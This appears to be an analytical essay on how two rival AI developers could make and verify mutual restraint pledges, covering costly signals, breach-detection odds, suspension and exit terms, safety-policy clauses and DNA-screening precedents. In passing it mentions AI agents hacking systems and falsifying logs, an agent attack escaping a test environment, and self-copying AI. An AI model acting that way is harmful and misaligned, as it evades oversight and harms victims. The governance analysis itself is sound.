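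According to Freedom Bunker's *'Little Time To Lose'* (2026), no company has formally signed the ten principles, which have no enforcement mechanism and don't require reporting. But one principle relevant to A and B calls for international agreement on red lines for biological weapons, AI that copies itself without permission, and attacks on critical systems. A could cite it when inviting other American companies, since several of them helped to write it. A Chinese developer might see it as another group with rules written in advance.

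### Two rivals that kept a secret

In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI gave a small example of companies holding back findings. They jointly announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and withheld their methods. Both also brought forward to the first half of 2027 their own move to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. HeadTopics' *King Charles warns little time to lose* notes that encryption protects everything from online banking to national infrastructure.

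This was easier than the pledge between A and B. Each company would have gained little by publishing an attack on systems it uses itself, so it had good reason to keep quiet whatever the other did. Each also knew from its own work that the other's claim was plausible, and both could go to the same government.

B could not tell which algorithms were weak, whether its own systems were at risk or whether American intelligence agencies were already using the discovery. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, confirmed that the finding was new and valid. China had no such briefing. Even when two companies withhold a dangerous discovery responsibly, they can alarm a rival government that doesn't know who else has it.

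A and B could reduce that alarm with a narrow rule. If either found a weakness in software or encryption that people use in both countries, it would tell the other which systems needed replacing, and by when, but not how to attack them. Even this warning could help an attacker decide where to look, and A might need government permission to send it.

### What makes a promise believable

Patell and Guest (2026) study a much harder case in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use extremely powerful AI to threaten their survival, even if it could. Rivals who did not believe this might attack first. The paper sorts costly signals, which back a promise with more than words, by when the cost arises and whether that cost depends on keeping the promise.

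| Signal | When the cost arises | Does it depend on conduct? | How A could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | At once | No | Pay to set up a vetting office |
| Installment cost | Later | No | Fund the inspectors every year |
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, only a breach triggers it | Promise publicly, and put the promise in its legally binding safety framework |
| Reducible cost | At once | Yes, keeping the promise recovers it | Leave a deposit that it forfeits after a breach |

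Sunk and installment costs do little to reassure a rival in this setting. A state that secretly plans to dominate others gains even more from being left in peace than an honest state does, so it would accept the same costs to look harmless and would still have the same reasons to attack afterward. Similarly, if A spends 3 on a vetting office, it still gains 2 by cheating.

A deposit does change the calculation. With the first set of quarterly payoffs, a company that cheats gains 2 and loses 18 if someone discovers it. If it also forfeits a deposit F, cheating does not pay when

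d × (18 + F) ≥ 2,

where d is the chance of discovery each quarter. A deposit of 22, or about seven quarters' earnings under the pledge, reduces the required chance from 11% to 5%. To make a 2% chance enough, the deposit would have to be 82, which is more than 27 quarters' earnings. Deposits can therefore make up for mediocre detection but not for almost none.

Deposits also make false alarms expensive. If an honest company lost its deposit of 22 to a false alarm in 5% of quarters, it would lose an average of 1.1 a quarter, more than half of the 2 it gains from the pledge. The holder should therefore pay out only on strong evidence. It should also be in a country that neither government can easily pressure, since either might freeze the money.

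Patell and Guest identify two problems that weaken all these signals. The power shift problem is that extremely powerful AI could be worth so much that no fine or damaged reputation would matter to the state that had it. The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims can change, so a sincere promise today is weak evidence of what the next government will do. The power shift problem is less severe for A and B, because they stand to gain extra sales rather than world domination. But they are just as exposed to changes of leadership, since a new chief executive could drop the pledge within a week.

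The strongest method is a foreclosure guarantee, which removes the option of breaking the promise. For instance, a state could build only AI systems that lack the dangerous ability or that always refuse to use it. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably. Rivals would also need proof that no secret system existed, and an AI that kept the promise might still help build a successor that broke it. B could use a weaker version by removing hacking material from a model's training data before publishing the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

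Game theorists call private assurances between diplomats cheap talk, because giving them requires no sacrifice. Patell and Guest think regular meetings are still useful, because they show whether the other side's aims are changing and give negotiators a place to arrange signals that do require sacrifice. A promise doesn't have to remove every doubt, since a rival that is unsure whether America could or would dominate it may need only a little reassurance to decide against attacking.

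Patell and Guest cite research that found Chinese military analysts consistently treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. B's government may therefore judge A partly by what Washington does, and A's promises cannot bind Washington.

### Whom to invite first

The most valuable early members are the developers most likely to publish a similar model soon. A company that is two years behind can join later. Suppose four outsiders each have a 10% chance every quarter of publishing a model as strong as A's and B's. The chance that none does so within a year is 19%. If two of them join and keep the pledge, that chance rises to 43%, and if three do, it rises to 66%.

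Adding members also makes false alarms more likely. If A and B each check the other with a 5% error rate, at least one false alarm occurs in about 10% of quarters. With four members who all check one another, there are 12 checks, and the share rises to 46%. If a neutral institute checks each of the four once instead, the share is 19%. A and B should therefore set up the institute before they recruit anyone.

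Among real Chinese developers, Z.ai looks like the easiest first member. According to Singer, only one of the 17 companies that signed the Chinese commitments had also signed the Seoul ones. That company was Z.ai, then called Zhipu. It also delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety reasons. Moonshot would be the next to approach, because its models are close to the frontier and it has already tried to limit their hacking ability. DeepSeek matters too, but its engineer's distrust suggests it would join only after seeing the terms work.

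Choosing the American member is more awkward. Anthropic has written the most about mutual restraint, but it campaigns for chip controls, refuses to sell to Chinese companies and has accused several of them, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. Those disputes would complicate any invitation from Anthropic. OpenAI has made similar accusations about distillation. A convener from a third country could issue the invitation instead. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that Britain has some standing because it isn't competing with the two leaders.

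### From visible promises to hidden ones

A and B could make their promises in the following order, moving to the next only after both have kept the earlier ones for a few quarters.

| Step | Promise | What it costs | How the other side can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish the hacking test and the rules for vetting customers | Very little | Read them |
| 2 | Give warning when an agent breaks into systems in the other's country | Embarrassment, possibly lawsuits | Compare warnings with victims' reports |
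| 3 | Announce open-weight releases a month ahead and let the institute test the models | Some delay, mostly for B | See whether notice came before release |
| 4 | B withholds the weights of models above the threshold for three months; A sells such models only to vetted customers | Lost adoption for B, lost sales for A | Look for published weights; send test applications |
| 5 | Let inspectors read customer files | Exposure of business secrets | The institute's verdict |
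| 6 | Prove which model answers each customer | New equipment and greater exposure | Rechecks of random samples |
| 7 | Limit internal use | Slower research | Hardly at all today |

The warning in step 2 is the best first promise that goes beyond publishing documents. It follows directly from what happened in July, and both governments have already agreed to set up a channel for such warnings. It does not restrict sales, so it carries little risk under competition law, and B can keep it without more chips. The companies could send warnings through their governments where secrecy or export rules required it. But a victim may never notice an intrusion, especially if the agents falsify the logs, so a quarter without warnings is only weak evidence that nothing happened.

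Step 3 requires more of B than of A because A does not publish weights. A could balance this by letting the institute test its hosted models a month before launch. In step 4, both companies give up something they could sell.

Promises that are easy to keep mainly give the two companies practice in working together. They are weak evidence that a partner is sincere, because an insincere one would usually keep them too. Suppose A thinks there is a 50% chance that B is sincere, that a sincere B would always keep its promises, and that an insincere B would keep an easy one 90% of the time. If B keeps an easy promise, A's confidence rises only to 53%. If an insincere B would keep a hard promise only 40% of the time, keeping one raises A's confidence to 71%, and keeping two raises it to 86%.

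In the trust dilemma with the harm from hackers at 6, A needed to be more than 80% sure of B before holding back. B could earn that confidence by keeping two promises that required significant sacrifice, or 14 in a row that required little. These figures assume that each promise is a separate test. An insincere partner might keep all the early promises to reach the step where it would gain the most by cheating, so A should never let one step put much more at risk than the step before it.

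The limit on internal use comes last, although it is the only promise in the table that might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. A could promise to test its strongest agents only on machines with no route to the internet, but B could not see whether it did. Even a sincere promise might not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had believed its test environment was secure.

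## Writing terms for suspected breaches and for exit

A developer can appear to have broken the agreement when it hasn't. Suppose hackers break into an American company using a model that behaves like B's strongest one. B may have sold it to someone it never vetted, a cloud partner may have resold access, a thief may have taken the weights, or another developer may have trained a similar model. A and B should agree on how to handle such a case before they sign, because after an accusation each will prefer the procedure that helps its own side.

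### What one alarm is worth

Suppose B breaks the pledge in 5% of quarters, and A's checks raise an alarm in 60% of quarters with a breach and 5% of quarters without one. Over 1,000 quarters, the 50 with a breach would produce 30 alarms, and the 950 without one would produce about 48. A single alarm therefore has about a 39% chance of coming from a breach.

An alarm is 12 times as likely in a quarter with a breach as in an honest one, so each independent alarm multiplies the odds of a breach by 12. The odds start at 1 to 19. One alarm raises them to 12 to 19, and a second raises them to 144 to 19, a probability of 88%. If the second check raises no alarm, the probability is 21%.

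The second alarm adds this much only if it is independent of the first. Suppose half the false alarms have a cause that would also mislead the second check, such as an error in B's customer database. A second alarm then raises the probability from 39% to only 42%. If the first alarm came from customer records, the second check should use a different method, such as rerunning samples of B's logged work.

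A can use these figures to decide when to retaliate. With the first set of quarterly payoffs, A earns 3 while both companies keep the pledge and 1 while both sell freely. If A earns 0 by holding back while B cheats, ending its restraint for a quarter gains it 1 when B is cheating and loses it 2 when B is honest. Retaliating is therefore worthwhile only if a breach is more than 67% likely. A should ask questions and inspect after one alarm, and can retaliate after two.

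The table compares two rules for suspending the pledge. During a suspension, both companies sell freely for a fixed time and then resume the pledge. Its figures are based on the assumptions that a company gives next quarter's earnings a weight of 0.9, that cheating alone earns 5, and that both checks fit into one quarter.

| Rule | Chance that a breach leads to suspension | Chance that an honest quarter does | Shortest suspension that deters B | Share of time honest companies spend suspended |
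|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend after one alarm | 60% | 5% | 3 quarters | 13% |
| Suspend after two independent alarms | 36% | 0.25% | 4 quarters | 1% |

Waiting for the second alarm lets more breaches go unpunished, but it protects honest companies enough to justify a slightly longer suspension. If cheating alone earned 12, neither rule would deter B, however long the suspension, and A and B would need better checks.

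A's response also has to make B lose more than B gained by cheating. If B cheated for one quarter and A responded with a one-quarter suspension, B would gain 2 and face a 36% chance of losing 1.8.

A and B should define the trigger as a number of alarms, because they will disagree about how likely a breach is. If A thought B cheated in 20% of quarters, a single alarm would make A 75% sure that B had cheated. B knows whether it cheated and would see A's confidence as prejudice.

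### From a question to a suspension

The pledge could set out four stages. The time limits are suggestions, chosen so that the first two stages take less than a quarter.

| Stage | What starts it | What follows | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | One alarm | A sends its evidence to B and the neutral institute; B preserves its records and answers | 3 days to preserve records, 14 to answer |
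| Inspection | An answer that leaves the alarm unexplained, or no answer | The institute runs a second check on a different kind of evidence | 30 days |
| Suspension | A second alarm, or strong weights that B has openly published | Both companies may sell hosted access freely, but neither may publish weights in response | 4 quarters, then the pledge resumes |
| Exit | A second suspension within two years, or a decision to leave | Either company may give notice | 90 days |

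The agreement should list what can count as an alarm, which could include a failed test application, an unexplained gap in the logs or a security firm's technical report. An anonymous accusation or a newspaper story could justify a question but should not count towards a suspension. Published weights need no second check, since anyone can download and test them.

If an attack is in progress, B should cut off suspicious accounts within hours rather than wait 14 days. The agreement should state that cutting them off is not an admission of fault, because B's lawyers might otherwise advise it to leave the accounts open.

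If nobody has the job of investigating, an accusation can go unresolved for years. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile banned by the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Russia denied it. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, and the commission where the two governments could raise complaints did not settle the matter. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

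B could also block the institute's inspection. If an honest company would refuse access one time in ten and a cheating one seven times in ten, a refusal after the first alarm raises the probability of a breach from 39% to 82%. But if the Chinese government has barred the inspectors, B would refuse whether or not it was cheating, so A learns nothing from the refusal. The pledge should let A suspend its own duties while the ban lasts, without treating B as guilty.

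Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has internal versions of several of these terms. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously and choose who receives the report. The company promises to investigate promptly and to update its board every quarter. Outside reviewers get the risk report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment publicly. But if Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a serious safety risk, it "may" tell the public but doesn't have to, and B would want a right to be told.

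The terms should also separate minor slips from serious breaches. Anthropic (2026) lists several small failures it found in its own compliance in 2024, including a round of tests it finished three days late. A slip like that should lead to a correction and a note in the record. If it led to a suspension, companies would stop admitting their slips.

B should also have a reason to report its own accidents. B loses 6.2 in today's terms from a four-quarter suspension, so if an unreported accident has a 36% chance of discovery, B loses 2.2 on average by keeping quiet. If reporting an accident brings only a one-quarter suspension, B loses 1.8 and so does better by reporting. The shorter suspension should not apply to deliberate breaches, because B could gain 2 by cheating, confess, lose 1.8 and still be better off.

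To return, B would correct the fault, pass one inspection and resume the pledge on the date already set. It shouldn't have to confess, because a Chinese company might rather leave for good than admit wrongdoing to an American rival.

### Leaving, and when the terms expire

Without a notice period, B could withdraw on Monday and publish its weights on Tuesday without breaking any promise. Ninety days' notice would give A time to respond and defenders time to fix flaws. The pledge should keep covering every model during that time, including any that B finishes after giving notice.

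North Korea found a loophole in a clause of this kind. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was lifting the suspension and that its withdrawal would take effect the next day. A and B should specify that a company that cancels its notice and later decides to leave must give the full 90 days' notice again.

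A fixed end date would weaken the pledge, since neither company would have anything to lose by breaking it in the last quarter. The pledge could instead continue until one company gives notice, with each capability threshold expiring after six months unless both companies renew it. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best hosted ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, so an older threshold may no longer keep hackers from getting the capabilities it covers.

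### Clauses that depend on a rival

Companies' safety policies already contain conditional promises, which Holden Karnofsky's 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment calls if-then commitments. If a model has a certain dangerous ability, the developer must delay it until certain safeguards are in place. For example, if a model could guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure that users can't get this help from it and that terrorists can't steal its weights.

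People who disagree about when such abilities will arrive can still accept the same commitment, because it requires little beyond testing until those abilities arrive. Tests are imprecise, so Karnofsky suggests that the duty begin when a model gets close to the dangerous ability.

An if-then commitment depends on the developer's own model, but in April 2025 OpenAI added a condition about other companies. It wrote that if a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. In its later *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI said it would keep using and developing the policy that contains the clause.

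Anthropic made a larger change on 24 February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of risk. Anthropic replaced that commitment with plans for itself and recommendations for the whole industry. In the current text, it says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Semafor quoted one executive as explaining that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

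Anthropic kept some promises that depend on its competitors. The first two in the table apply only to models that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research, while the third has no such limit.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
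| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The second promise is close to mutual restraint. But none of the three promises requires a delay in perhaps the most likely situation, where several developers are about equally advanced and one of them is careless. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even then, and that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

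Anthropic argues for conditions on the grounds that if careful developers stop alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the best models. Conditions may also lead a company to promise more, because signing is less risky when it knows it can withdraw if its rivals cheat.

The opposing argument is that one careless company can release all the others from their commitments. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's June proposal for a pause conditional on every rival joining as a promise the company will never have to keep, because some rival will always refuse. If competitors each independently have a 90% chance of meeting the standard, there is a 59% chance that all of them meet it when there are five, and a 35% chance when there are ten.

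Changing a promise also damages trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a rival deciding whether to rely on a developer's word would probably care more about whether the developer had kept its promises than about whether it had reserved the right to change them.

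Holding back alone may be less costly than the companies suggest. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after it announced its delay in November. This is weak evidence because, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that day, and Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share-sale filing.

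The payoffs for A and B suggest that if an outside developer, C, publishes an equally strong model, the pledge should let them sell models of that strength, but it should still bind them if C's model is weaker. When C published a weaker model, A and B each earned 8 by keeping the pledge and 6 if both broke it, so a clause that released them after any outside release would lower each company's payoff by 2 in that case. When C published an equally strong model, they each earned 4 by keeping the pledge and 6 by dropping it.

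The release should therefore only raise the threshold to C's score, once the institute has confirmed it. The pledge still covers anything stronger. OpenAI's duty to confirm and announce a change is worth copying, but OpenAI decides for itself what counts as "comparable". A and B should leave that decision to the institute, since either might exaggerate a rival's carelessness to escape the pledge.

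### How companies kept earlier promises

In 2023, fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. For each company, two of the researchers independently looked for answers in what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple lowest with 13%.

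The scores measure disclosure as much as conduct, because a company that did the work but published nothing got no credit. This matters most for the commitment to protect model weights, where 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits the individual scores it describes. Some high scores are also weak evidence of conduct. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such products passed automatically.

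The two scorers initially agreed on only 76% of the answers, and Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on vague commitments. The scorers were careful researchers with no stake in the result, so A and B can expect to disagree more often over similar wording. The White House commitments also had no procedure for checking whether companies kept them.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks, and four more joined later. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said in a February 2025 press release that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every part of the promise (reprinted in Journal of Cyber Policy as *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*, 2025). By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).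 Nine of the policies had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development. No Chinese company was among the twelve. Z.ai, a signatory, published its framework with Concordia AI only in 2026.

Those policies did badly against a stricter standard. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

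Anthropic scored 80% in Wang and colleagues' White House study and 34% in Stelling and colleagues' study, while Cohere scored 43% and 8%. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any reasonable public step towards a loosely worded promise, whereas Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a written policy was as thorough as those in industries with decades of experience. Neither group could observe whether the companies followed their policies in private.

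Stelling and colleagues found many phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" around important decisions, including whether to pause. They also warn that companies which measure their risk against competitors' could lower their standards together. A and B could avoid some of these problems by having two outsiders apply each draft clause to the same invented cases, then rewriting any clause on which the outsiders disagree.

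A more recent pledge leaves similar gaps. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. The accord also sets no common testing method and appoints no shared auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two signatories could therefore pass their audits while meeting different standards.

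### How DNA makers refuse customers

Companies that make DNA to order have shared a practice of refusing dangerous sales for much longer. A customer sends a genetic sequence and receives the physical DNA, which could help someone malicious build a virus. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which has since had members in the United States, Europe and China. Members compare each gene order with a database of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. If they can't resolve a concern, they refuse the order.

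The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's gene-synthesis capacity. The rest belongs to companies that never promised to screen, and a buyer needs only one of them to accept an order. Laboratories can also make short pieces of DNA themselves with benchtop machines. American guidance from 2010 covered only double-stranded orders of at least 200 base pairs (the units of DNA), so a buyer could order shorter pieces and join them. In 2023, officials recommended lowering the minimum to 50.

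Screening can fail even where companies do it. In an experiment coordinated with the FBI, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Even if screening improved so much that each seller missed only one disguised order in ten, a buyer who tried five sellers would have a 41% chance of success.

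The companies have also worked together to fix a weakness in their screening. Microsoft researchers found that AI could redesign toxic proteins so that screening software failed to recognise the genes that encode them. They told software makers and DNA companies before publishing the finding in 2025. The updated software still missed about 3% of the redesigned versions most likely to work.

A and B could copy the DNA companies' common customer checks and private sharing of weaknesses, but the practice is less likely to last between them. Dangerous orders are a tiny part of the DNA business, so refusing them costs little and members have little reason to cheat. A and B would be turning away many ordinary customers who have not been vetted, and each could gain by serving those the other refused.
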